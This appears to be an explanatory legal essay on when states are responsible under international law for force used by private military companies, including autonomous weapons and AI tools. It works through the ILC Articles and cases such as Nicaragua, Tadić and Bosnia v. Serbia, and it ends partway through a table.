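# State Responsibility for Autonomous Force Used Through Private Companies

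## What makes a state responsible for force used by someone else?

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has broken its international obligations and what it then owes to others. It is easier to apply when a state's own soldiers, police or officials do the harm than when someone outside the government does. A government may hire a private military company, a business that sells armed or military services, to guard a site, train an army, fly drones or fight. The company may be registered in one state (the home state), paid by another (the contracting state) and operate in a third (the territorial state). It may also bring software that picks out targets, or weapons that attack without a person choosing whom to hit. When civilians die, lawyers must determine whether the killing counts as the act of any of these states or only of the company.

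The starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles with an official commentary, known as the ILC Articles. The Commission is a group of legal experts whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to codify international law. The Articles contain what lawyers call secondary rules, which determine whose conduct counts as the state's and what follows when that conduct breaks a primary rule. The primary rules, including those on when a state may use force and whom it may attack, come from the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions, human rights treaties and custom. Unless a special rule displaces them, the Articles apply to a tariff dispute and to a drone strike alike.

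### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. This step is necessary because a state can act only through people. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that an "act of the State" must involve "some action or omission by a ...".

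Either element can be present without the other. If a contractor under a state's complete control shoots an enemy fighter in battle, the shooting is the state's act, but there is no breach if the law of armed conflict allowed it. If a company with no link to any government massacres villagers, that is a crime, but no state has committed a wrongful act unless it failed in some duty of its own. The Commission observed that cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew or must have known of them and warned nobody. The claim did not depend on proof that Albania had laid them. Due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by actors it does not control, rests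 on the same idea.

The Commission did not make fault or damage a general condition of responsibility, though readers who know criminal law or accident law may expect both. Whether the state must have meant the harm or been careless, and whether somebody must have suffered damage, depends on the primary rule. Genocide, for instance, requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, so the International Court of Justice gave nearly a hundred paragraphs to intent in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), its judgment of 19 November on the treatment of the Rohingya minority. Other obligations depend on negligence, and some on the result alone. The Commission's example of a breach without damage is a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach even if no other party can point to a loss.

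Lack of intent is not a general defence. If software mistakes a wedding for a military convoy, the lack of intent may defeat a claim of genocide but not a claim under a rule that doesn't require intent.

A state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. In 1923 Germany argued that its neutrality orders had barred it from letting the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that one state's orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. Similarly, a national statute authorising a company's strikes would not excuse the state if those strikes breached its international obligations.

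International law recognises excuses, including self-defence and consent. A government that validly agrees to a foreign contractor's strikes on its soil cannot complain that they violated its sovereignty, provided they stayed within what it agreed to. But its consent does not excuse breaches of obligations owed to other states. Under Article 26, no excuse covers the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

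### When private conduct becomes the state's

What private people and companies do is, to begin with, not the conduct of the state. Holding the state's passport or registering a business there does not change this. No single article lays the rule down in so many words. It follows from the way the Commission built the chapter on attribution, which lists the links that make conduct the state's and leaves everything else private. The list runs from Article 4 to Article 11:

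- **Article 4:** organs of the state, such as its army, police, ministries and courts, whatever their rank or function.
- **Article 5:** bodies outside the state that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as detention or policing, while they act in that capacity.
- **Article 6:** organs on loan from another state, while they exercise the borrowing state's governmental authority.
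- **Article 7:** organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so long as they act in their official capacity.
- **Article 8:** people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.
- **Article 9:** people who step in to exercise governmental authority when the official authorities are absent or have collapsed and the situation calls for it.
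- **Article 10:** a rebel movement that becomes the new government or founds a new state.
- **Article 11:** conduct that the state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Arguments about whether a state is responsible for a company's use of force mostly concern Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11. The sharpest dispute is over how much state control Article 8 requires, and international courts have given different answers.

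Article 7 covers organs and bodies with governmental authority, but it does not mention people whose only link to the state is instruction, direction or control under Article 8. If a policeman tortures a prisoner against orders, the torture is still the state's act, but if a contractor who falls only under Article 8 does the same, the state has more room to argue that he was no longer doing what it had told him to do. Whether a state is responsible when a company exceeds its orders can therefore depend on which article the company comes under.

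The same conduct can be attributed to several states at once, as the Commission noted, so a contracting state does not escape responsibility merely because the territorial state was also giving orders. An injured state may pursue each of them, though it cannot recover more than its loss. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding a wrongful act by another state, but the Articles contain no equivalent for aid to a private company. A government that arms a firm without directing it is therefore responsible, if at all, under some other rule.

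### What follows from responsibility

One killing can give rise to three separate kinds of liability. The person who fired, or who gave the order, may be tried for a crime, and the prosecutor must prove that person's own guilt. The company may be sued for damages in a national court under that country's law. The state may be responsible to other states under international law. Article 58 does not affect the liability of individuals, and the Commission left the responsibility of companies out of the Articles. A contractor's conviction therefore does not make the state that hired him responsible, and a judgment against the state does not convict any individual.

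*The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (IIMM, 2026), a briefing from the United Nations investigators for Myanmar, describes the proceedings as being about the government's responsibility, not the criminal liability of individuals. The Court found Myanmar responsible. According to *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (Becker and Trapp, 2026), this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The attacks it examined were largely the work of Myanmar's own military, a state organ under Article 4, so the case did not involve the complication of force used through private companies.

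A responsible state must stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and, where circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation, which takes three forms. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or wildly disproportionate. Compensation covers damage that can be measured in money. Satisfaction addresses any remaining injury and may be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. Because restitution cannot undo a civilian's death, disputes after an unlawful strike are mostly about compensation and satisfaction.

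The Court ordered Myanmar to pay reparations, prosecute the suspects and let those who fled return safely, according to PBS News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya* (2026). The order to prosecute connects state responsibility with individual criminal responsibility, because the Court cannot try a general itself but can order a state to do so.

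Normally the injured state brings the claim. Under Article 48, any state may also act when the obligation is owed to the whole international community, and any member of a group of states may act when the obligation protects the group's collective interest. This is why The Gambia, in West Africa, could sue over what happened in villages in Myanmar. The victims themselves cannot sue before the Court.

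These remedies are weaker in practice than in theory. The Court has no power to enforce its rulings. An injured state may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, but it may not use force. The Court has also rarely awarded compensation. According to a United Nations report, its only award in the twentieth century was in the Corfu Channel case.

### The standing of the Articles

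The ILC Articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only as far as they reflect customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Courts treat much of the text as custom. The International Court of Justice applied Articles 4 and 8 as custom in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. In *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023), the United Nations recorded 453 instances up to January 2022 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles or their drafts and commentaries.

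Governments still disagree about whether to turn the Articles into a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in late 2025, records that several delegations favoured a treaty for legal certainty, while others feared that negotiation would upset rules that states already accept. The United States was among the cautious states. Thornton (2025) argued in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that many of the Articles serve as an authoritative guide but that certain others, which she did not name, go beyond existing custom. The Assembly will take the matter up again in 2028, and until then a state in a dispute can still argue that a particular article does not bind it.

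### Drones, decision tools, autonomous weapons and agents

News reports often use "drone" and "AI weapon" for machines that raise quite different legal questions. A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A person flies it over a radio or satellite link, picks the target and releases the weapon. Deciding whether a strike is attributable to a state therefore means finding the pilot and asking who the pilot was working for, as it would for a person who fired a rifle.

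An AI decision-support tool is software that sifts intelligence and makes recommendations, such as a ranked list of possible targets, while people decide whether to approve a strike. Disputes tend to be about how carefully the person checked the recommendation and who is responsible for errors the supplier built into the software.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may do so hours before the attack, without knowing who will die. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps it chooses itself, such as writing code, operating other programs or sending messages. It need not be a weapon. A company could use one to schedule surveillance flights or break into a network, and because the agent chooses its own steps, it may do things that nobody ordered or foresaw.

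A system's category can change without new hardware, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon. In all four cases, a court could not attribute the machine's own conduct to a state, because the Commission requires a human being or group. The lawyer has to find the human conduct behind the machine, which gets harder as the machine makes more of the choices.

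### Responsibility laundering

Some lawyers worry that states can exploit these rules through responsibility laundering, which means arranging force through intermediaries so that its unlawful results are not legally the state's acts. The term conflates three distinct moves, which an invented case can illustrate. A defence ministry wants to destroy a rebel group across the border. If it sends its own air force and the pilots bomb a market, the bombing is clearly attributable to the state under Article 4.

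The ministry could instead put a separate company between itself and the act. The pilots would then be private employees, perhaps of a shell firm with no assets, and their conduct would not be attributed to the state by default. Anyone accusing the ministry would have to show that the company's conduct falls under Article 5, 8 or 11, or that the company is a state organ in all but name. The concern extends beyond warfare. *Attribution in International Law* (2024), which examines whether the Commission's rules are flexible enough for present conditions, argues that outsourcing public functions has reduced state control and, with it, potential state responsibility.

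The ministry could also keep its instructions vague. The contract calls on the company to "stabilise the border district" and names no targets. Article 8 concerns instructions, direction or control "in carrying out the conduct", and the conduct here is the bombing of the market. The ministry can say, perhaps truthfully, that it never asked for the bombing.

The company might instead release autonomous weapons over the district, and one of them might select the market, so that not even the company's staff chose it. An accuser must then identify which earlier human decision counts as the conduct and, if the primary rule requires intent, find the intent in that decision.

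A state may try to distance itself from force by hiring a company, giving vague orders or leaving a choice to a machine. Each move works against a different part of the law and can be used without the others. The first two are far older than AI. The third does little to help a state avoid attribution if its own army launched the weapon. Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that armed forces are state organs and that using AI does not change the two conditions of responsibility. She sees the main difficulty when an armed group outside the state uses AI, because it then becomes extremely hard to prove that a state directed the particular violation. Lawyers who think the existing rules suffice can cite her point about armed forces, while those who see a gap can cite her point about armed groups. All three moves are present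 when a state gives a loosely worded contract to a company with autonomous weapons, and the outcome then depends heavily on how much control Article 8 requires.

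## How much control over a private force makes its acts the state's?

The leading judgments on this question concern rebel armies and paramilitary units. The judges never had to decide whether a private military company had acted for the state that hired it, so lawyers argue about companies by analogy. The closest parallel is in the oldest of these cases, in which the United States backed a rebel army in Nicaragua and also kept a small team of foreigners on its own payroll.

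### The contras and the harbour mines

In July 1979 the left-wing Sandinista movement took power in Nicaragua from President Anastasio Somoza. Some of his supporters, including former members of his National Guard, took up arms against the new government and became known as the contras. The United States began funding them in 1981, and Nicaragua sued it in 1984. The International Court of Justice decided the case in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and took no further part, so the judges had to establish the facts largely from Nicaragua's evidence, press reports and public statements by American officials.

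Nicaragua described the contras as mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, organised, paid and commanded, which would have made every murder they committed an American act. The Court accepted much of this description. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra group, the FDN, and that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. Press reports cited by the Court put the force at 500 men in December 1981 and 12,000 in November 1983. But small armed bands had existed before the American money arrived, so the Court could not find that the United States had created the contras. It also could not find that the United States had devised all their strategy. Nicaragua argued that every offensive had followed new funding. The Court replied that the contras may have been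 unable to attack until the money came, but this did not show that the United States had planned the attacks.

The Court then asked two separate questions. One was whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so far under its control, that a court should treat them as an American organ. This is the test of complete dependence. A group that meets it is treated like an army or a ministry under Article 4, and everything it does in that role is the state's act, whoever ordered it. The United States had the potential to control the contras because it could threaten to cut off aid, but the judges saw no clear evidence that it had actually controlled them "in all fields". The contras also kept fighting after American military aid stopped at the end of September 1984.

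The other question was whether the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras allegedly killed, tortured or kidnapped people. Here a claimant has to connect the state to the operation at issue, but does not have to show that the group lacked independence. The Court held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation was not enough without further evidence that the United States had directed or enforced the crimes.

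Choosing the contras' targets did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because this part of Nicaragua's complaint was about what the contras did to people, not which places they attacked. An adviser may pick a militia post and plan the raid on it, and the fighters may then shoot their prisoners on their own initiative. The judges thought the contras could well have committed such acts without American control, so they left the contras responsible for those acts and held the United States responsible for its own. By arming and training the contras, it had broken the rules against intervention and the use of force, and with a CIA manual on psychological warfare it had encouraged them to breach humanitarian law.

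By contrast, the Court attributed the mining of Nicaragua's harbours to the United States, although the men who laid the mines held no American office. In early 1984 men in speedboats laid mines in or near the ports of El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino, and the explosions injured people and damaged ships. The men were Latin Americans of unidentified nationality, not contras. The CIA paid them and called them Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets, or UCLAs. The Court found that the American president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines, and that the men had acted on that agency's instructions, with its agents supervising them and providing logistic support.

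The judges took the same view of several raids on ports and oil installations, including an attack on Corinto in October 1983 that destroyed five storage tanks. UCLAs carried out the raids with speedboats and guns supplied by the United States, and American agents helped plan and direct them. According to one report that the Court mentioned, the helicopter pilots were American civilians under contract to the CIA, which makes the case similar to one involving a modern company. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, swore that the CIA had told his group to claim responsibility for attacks the group had not taken part in, although the Court thought his evidence on the raids was probably hearsay. The Court did not attribute an air attack on Managua's airport to the United States, because there was no evidence that the CIA had planned it, although another contra group had reportedly bought the aircraft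 from the CIA.

The outcomes differed because American officials had decided to lay the mines, which was itself the unlawful act, and had told the men to do it. Pay does not explain the difference, since both the men who laid the mines and the contras took American money.

### Tadić and overall control

Thirteen years later the ICTY (1999), the United Nations tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the wars of the former Yugoslavia, rejected the effective control test as a general rule. The case was the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The trial judges had convicted him of crimes against Muslims in north-western Bosnia in 1992 but acquitted him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, which require an international conflict. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, leaving a Bosnian Serb army behind. The grave breaches charges could stand only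 if that army was acting for Yugoslavia, because otherwise the war had become an internal one.

The appeal judges therefore had to classify a war rather than rule on a state's responsibility. They still turned to the law of state responsibility because they found no test in humanitarian law for when fighters act on behalf of a state. They thought the conditions had to be the same for both purposes.

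They gave two reasons for departing from Nicaragua. First, the rule is meant to prevent states from acting through private people and then disowning them, and they saw no reason why that should require a high degree of control in every case. Second, they relied on precedent. In the 1920s a claims commission had held Mexico responsible for a killing by a member of an irregular auxiliary force without asking whether anyone had ordered it. A tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States had taken much the same approach to revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their homes in February 1979.

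Under the judges' test, a state has overall control of an organised armed group when it equips and finances the group and also coordinates its military activity or helps to plan it in general terms. Money, weapons and training alone are not enough. The state need not choose targets or order particular operations, and once it has overall control, the group's crimes count as the state's acts even if the state gave instructions against them. The judges required more extensive and compelling evidence when the fighting takes place outside the controlling state's territory, and they found it in Bosnia. Belgrade had transferred its own officers to the new Bosnian Serb army, still paid that army's officers, and supervised its operations.

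The ICTY judges kept a stricter rule for individuals and for groups without a military structure, under which the state must have given specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. They reasoned that members of an organised group normally follow its rules and obey its leader, so a state that controls the group can expect to control its members, but has no such means of controlling a crowd. They placed the students who stormed the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 under the stricter rule, along with the UCLAs. The judges thus agreed with the Court's result on the harbour mines but disagreed with the test it had applied to the contras.

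Some of the precedents the Tribunal relied on are weaker than they look. It cited *Loizidou v. Turkey*, a European human rights case about property in northern Cyprus, but acknowledged that the case concerned Turkey's control over a local administration, not a fighting force. Eatwell's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* (2019), argues that the Tribunal misinterpreted and misapplied the case law, including *Loizidou* and the decisions of the two claims bodies.

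### Instructions, direction or control

The International Law Commission finished its Articles in 2001, two years after Tadić, and did not write the overall control test into Article 8. In its commentary, the Commission noted that the Tribunal had been dealing with individual criminal responsibility, and said that whether a state's control was sufficient should be judged case by case.

Article 8 has three alternative grounds, and a claimant needs only one of them. The Commission did not define the three words closely, but their ordinary meanings differ:

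- **Instructions:** the state tells someone to do a particular thing. A ministry hires a company to destroy a named bridge. There need be no continuing relationship.
- **Direction:** the state guides an operation as it unfolds. An official sits in the company's operations room and leads the raid.
- **Control:** the state has power over how the operation goes, including whether it goes ahead, and uses that power.

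Whichever ground the claimant chooses must relate to the conduct that broke the law. General influence over the company is not enough. The Commission added that founding or owning a company does not by itself give a state control in this sense, though a court may find otherwise if the state used its ownership to achieve a particular result.

Attribution is harder when the state's instructions were lawful but the company carried them out unlawfully. Suppose a ministry hires guards to escort aid convoys, and the guards open fire on a civilian car that comes too close. The Commission's general view is that a state which gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs "does not assume the risk" that they will act unlawfully. In doubtful cases, it would ask whether the conduct was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Firing on the car is arguably incidental, while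 robbing a village on a day off is not. But if the state had effective control over the escort, the shooting is its act even if the guards ignored a particular order.

The Commission's wording makes this hard to apply, and lawyers on both sides of the convoy shooting can quote its commentary. One passage seems to attribute to the state conduct that is incidental to the mission. Another excludes conduct that was only incidentally or peripherally associated with an operation and had escaped the state's control.

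In Tadić the judges were more willing to hold the state responsible. They gave the example of a private detective whom the authorities ask to protect a foreign diplomat but who seriously mistreats him instead. They thought the state would be responsible because it had specifically asked the detective to do the job, by analogy with the Article 7 rule on officials who exceed their authority. Under that approach, a ministry that gives a company a lawful task bears much more of the risk than it would under the Commission's.

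### Congo and Srebrenica

The Court returned to the subject in 2005, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had sued Uganda, which had invaded its territory and supported a Congolese rebel movement, the MLC, led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. Uganda admitted that it had given the MLC training and military support. The Court found no credible evidence that Uganda had created the movement, and no convincing evidence that Uganda controlled how Bemba used its help. It concluded that the rebels' conduct did not fall under Article 4, 5 or 8, so it did not need to decide how much control would have been sufficient.

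The International Court of Justice attributed the conduct of Uganda's own soldiers to Uganda whether or not the soldiers had obeyed orders. It did not attribute the rebels' crimes to Uganda, although Uganda had breached its own obligations by supporting the rebels.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco et al., 2025), a report by Chinese and European legal experts, cites this case as one in which the Court endorsed the attribution articles as customary law, and extends the point to all of Articles 4 to 11. In 2007 the Court was more cautious and left open the status of the articles other than 4 and 8.

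That 2007 ruling, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, is the Court's fullest discussion of control. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army under General Ratko Mladić captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Belgrade had long supplied and financed that army. It paid some of the officers' salaries and had processed Mladić's promotion the year before.

The judges first asked whether the army was an organ of the Yugoslav state, of which Serbia was the successor. They held that paying the officers' salaries did not make it one, because the Bosnian Serb leadership appointed the officers and, so far as the evidence showed, gave them their orders. The judges then applied the test of complete dependence, which they had developed to stop states from avoiding responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence is "purely fictitious". They said that a finding of complete dependence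 is exceptional and that the evidence did not support one. The Bosnian Serbs could not have conducted their most significant operations without Belgrade's help, but their disagreements with Belgrade over strategy showed a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

The Court held that Article 8 required proof that Belgrade had given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. Bosnia argued that control over the whole campaign should be enough because genocide consists of many separate acts. The Court refused to vary the rule according to the gravity of the wrong. It found on the evidence that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

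The judges took the same approach to the claim about the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit that filmed its murder of six Muslim prisoners. Two intercepted messages described the unit as part of Serbia's interior ministry, but both came from Bosnian Serb police officials and neither was addressed to Belgrade. The judges were not persuaded that the unit was a Serbian organ or that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the killings. The high standard of proof for a charge as grave as genocide made the claim harder to establish.

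Bosnia had asked the Court to follow Tadić. The judges declined, for three reasons:

- The Tribunal's jurisdiction covered only the criminal liability of individuals. Its views on state responsibility were not necessary to its task, and they did not carry the weight of its findings about crimes.
- Classifying a war and attributing an act are different questions, and logic does not require one test for both. Overall control may well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but the Court did not need to settle that.
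- A state is responsible only for its own conduct. Overall control stretches the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

The last reason is the most important. As the Court understands Article 8, the state is responsible because its own officials gave the order or controlled the operation. On this reading, if officials helped plan a war but had no part in a particular massacre, no official act makes the state responsible for the massacre. Supporters of Tadić can reply that helping to plan the war was itself an official act, and that the Tribunal had collected decisions in which courts had required only a general link. The Court did not examine those decisions individually.

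The International Court of Justice still found that Serbia had violated its separate obligation to prevent the genocide, according to its press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007).

### Control of territory: the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights also uses the phrase "effective control", but usually to mean control of an area. The judges use it to decide whether a state owes human rights duties to the people who live there. In *Loizidou* (1996), they found it unnecessary to decide whether Turkey exercised detailed control over the policies of the authorities in northern Cyprus. The large number of Turkish troops gave Turkey "effective overall control" of the area, and that made it responsible for what the local authorities did.

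The court took the same approach in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. Khachatryan's *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) asks whether this was the Strasbourg court's own "Nicaragua moment". The resemblance between the two cases is partly in the wording. Global Rights Compliance's *ECtHR Issues its Judgment in the Inter-State Case* (2025) summarises the earlier admissibility ruling as finding that Russia had exercised effective control over separate areas of eastern Ukraine from 11 May 2014. In 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the judges unanimously found that Russia had effective control over the self-proclaimed "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk.

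The case also covered the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, which killed everyone on board. The judges saw no need to decide exactly who had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for the acts of both its own forces and the separatists. Under the test in the Bosnian case, a claimant who could not show that Russian soldiers had fired it would have had to prove that the separatists depended completely on Russia, or that Russia had given instructions for that operation or had effective control over it.

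This gives victims of a private company a possible but limited way to hold the hiring state responsible. If the state's troops hold the district where the company works, a human rights court may find the state responsible without tracing each order. If the state holds no territory and only pays for strikes from abroad, victims cannot rely on its control of an area. The treaty also binds only its parties. According to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights*, the findings on Ukraine cover the period from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022, the day Russia ceased to be a party.

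### Which test fits a company?

The case for applying overall control to a company starts from the Tribunal's reason for treating organised groups differently from crowds. A private military company has directors, a chain of command, internal rules and often uniforms, and it can dismiss an employee who disobeys. The ICTY judges applied their test to military units and to "any other hierarchically organised group", which is broad enough to include a company. A state also agrees on a campaign and a price with the company as a whole, and may never discuss a particular raid. If responsibility depends on control over each operation, the state's lawyers can draft the contract so that officials stop just short of that control. Eatwell accepts that effective control allows sponsors to avoid direct responsibility by keeping their distance from their proxies, but she argues against overall control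 and would instead make the sponsor responsible for complicity.

Defenders of effective control can cite the words "in carrying out the conduct" in Article 8, which refer to the act rather than the general relationship. They can add that the Tribunal had armies and militias in mind, while a company may serve several clients, answers to its owners, and can turn down work. The client's right to cancel the contract resembles the American power to cut off the contras' aid, which the Court treated as only potential control. Overall control would also make a state that helped plan a campaign responsible for crimes committed during it, even those the state had forbidden and tried to stop.

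On this view, the complete dependence test already covers sham companies. Chen and colleagues give the example of a private cybersecurity firm and government institutions working as one team to manage an emergency. They argue that if the state keeps full authority over the team's activities, the team could count as a state organ even without formal status in national law. But the threshold is very high. Neither the contras nor the Bosnian Serb army met it, and a company with other customers and its own management is unlikely to.

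The choice of test changes the result in fewer situations than the argument might suggest:

| What the hiring state does | Complete dependence | Instructions or effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays and equips the company, which plans its own campaign | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Also helps to plan the campaign, but leaves each strike to the company | Not met | Probably not met | Met, if a company counts as an organised armed group |
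| Orders or runs one particular strike | Not met by that alone | Met for that strike | Not met by that alone |
| Runs the company as an instrument with no real autonomy | Met for everything it does in that role | Met for each strike the state orders or controls | Met |

The two sides disagree mainly about the second row, which probably describes many contracts. A claimant before the International Court of Justice can expect the stricter test, since the Court called it settled in 2007. The overall control test would give that claimant a better chance, but it would not change the result in the first row. A ministry that pays for a campaign and deliberately avoids learning the company's plans would fall outside both tests.

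## When does hiring or endorsing a company make its acts the state's?

A state may be responsible for a company's acts even if no official planned, ordered or controlled them. Article 5 applies when the state's law has given the company public power. Article 11 applies when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when the company's personnel belong to the state's armed forces. A state whose ministry pays for a campaign and avoids learning the plans could still be responsible under any of these articles.

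### Article 5, element by element

Article 5 applies to any "person or entity" that uses public power under the state's law, whether or not the state controls the operation. Maddocks concludes in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict* (2019) that a company's conduct could be the state's act even if the state did not influence how the company carried out the operation. A claimant might therefore find it easier to prove a case under Article 5 than under Article 8.

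Almost anyone can be a "person or entity" under Article 5. The International Law Commission had in mind public corporations, semi-public bodies and, in special cases, private companies, and it did not treat ownership as decisive. Most Chinese private military companies are state-owned, according to Ghahremani (2025), in *Symposium on PMSCs*, while American ones usually have private shareholders, but Article 5 sets the same test for both.

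Governmental authority is much harder to define. The Commission declined to define it because, beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. It listed four factors: the content of the powers, the way the state confers them, their purpose, and how far the company answers to the government for using them. Maddocks puts most weight on content, and treats a power to use force or to constrain what other people do as a strong sign of governmental authority. She gives little weight to supervision, since a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by failing to supervise.

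The Commission gives the example of a private security firm contracted to guard a prison. Its staff may detain and discipline people under a court's sentence or prison regulations, which no private person could do by agreement with another. If a guard starves a prisoner as punishment, the state has mistreated that prisoner, even if no official knew.

The example also suggests that a contract can count as empowerment by law, because the guards work under one. Although a contract is not itself the law of the state, James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the final draft, thought a public contract was enough if the law allowed the government to confer the function that way. The British government can make such contracts under its general executive powers, whereas other states need specific legislation.

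It is also unclear how detailed the authorisation must be. The Commission required the law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and said that permitting an activity as part of general regulation was not enough. Crawford did not think the law had to define the company's role exhaustively. Maddocks suggests that a guarding contract should say whom or what the guards protect, what equipment they may use and whether they may use force, but need not set out patrols or rules of engagement. On this view, a ministry that hires a company to "stabilise the border district" could argue that it never conferred a power to use force, though that argument would be weak if the same contract provided for armed drones.

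If a state authorises company A to operate military equipment and A subcontracts part of the work to company B without permission, the state has not empowered B. Maddocks thinks B's acts are then arguably not attributable to the state, particularly if the state ends the arrangement as soon as it finds out. She thinks this argument is weaker if the state knows about B and tolerates it.

Article 5 is most awkward to apply when a government ignores its own law. In 2011 the Syrian government armed an estimated 10,000 civilians, known as the Shabbiha, and used them alongside its security forces to crush demonstrations. They were plainly doing police work, but the government does not appear to have delegated that power lawfully. Companies that fight without a formal legal mandate, as Russia's Wagner Group did for years, raise the same difficulty. Read literally, Article 5 favours a government that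 arms people informally over one that authorises them by statute. Maddocks argues that the article may in practice reach further than its strict wording. The opposing argument is that the Commission deliberately chose the words "by the law of that State" and described the category as narrow.

Finally, the company must be exercising the public power at the time. The Commission gave the example of a railway company with police powers, whose staff act for the state when they use those powers but not when they sell tickets. A claimant therefore has to look at the particular act, not the company's business as a whole. In *Arbitrating attribution*, Hailes (2026) finds that tribunals in investment disputes have mistakenly applied the attribution rules to general conduct.

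### Are some functions governmental whoever performs them?

*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, argues for a simpler rule, under which a state is responsible when it employs a company to carry out functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. The article argues that Article 5, properly interpreted, contains this "inherent-to-state" standard, and maintains that the standard is already customary law. It criticizes the complete dependence and effective control tests for not fitting modern relationships between states and military companies, and so letting states use companies with impunity.

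If that is right, a claimant who shows that a state hired a company to bomb a rebel group would not need to find the order for a particular strike. A vague contract would also help the state less, because the nature of the work would determine whether the company's acts were the state's. The rule fits the purpose of Article 5, which the Commission wrote partly to stop states from avoiding responsibility by privatising public functions. Roberto Ago, who directed the Commission's work on the subject before Crawford, thought it absurd that a state should be responsible when its own organs perform a public function but not when a semi-public body does.

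The wording of Article 5 is less helpful to the argument. It requires that the law empower the company, and a state may hire a company for inherently governmental work without empowering it by law. In the United States, for example, a 2011 procurement policy lists 24 functions, including combat, that are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. A contract for combat might therefore be unlawful under American rules, and the United States could argue that its law had not empowered the company. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. But Article 5 makes domestic law part of the test for attribution, so that principle does not settle the question.

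The word "exclusive" is not in Article 5 either. The Commission referred to functions that state organs normally exercise, which is a looser requirement and can change over time. In 1971 Ago included public transport and the post among his examples of public tasks, and few people would now call either governmental. If states contract out enough of their fighting, they could argue that fighting is no longer exclusive to them.

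The claim about custom can also be challenged, since the International Court of Justice left the status of Article 5 open in 2007. In the earlier Nicaragua case, Ago, by then a judge, applied the idea in a separate opinion, writing that the United States had empowered the men who mined the harbours to exercise elements of its governmental authority. The majority relied instead on the instructions the men had been given.

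Another objection is that many of the services military companies sell are ordinary commercial ones. Banks, mines and shopping centres hire armed guards, and airlines hire mechanics, but few would say that these workers exercise public power. In 2017 about a third of the civilian contractors working for the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan did logistics and maintenance, and the rest did jobs such as construction and base support. The Commission also excluded powers that the law gives to people generally, such as self-defence, so a guard who shoots an attacker may be using a right that everyone has.

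Maddocks answers that the same service can change character with its setting. She would ask where the company works, whom it serves, how closely the work is tied to military operations, and whether the staff have powers that ordinary citizens lack. A guard who defends a military target against the enemy in wartime is taking part in the fighting, which she regards as inherently governmental. Put together, her criteria and the commercial objection give roughly these results:

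| What the company does for the state | Governmental authority? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out air strikes or raids | Almost certainly | States claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force |
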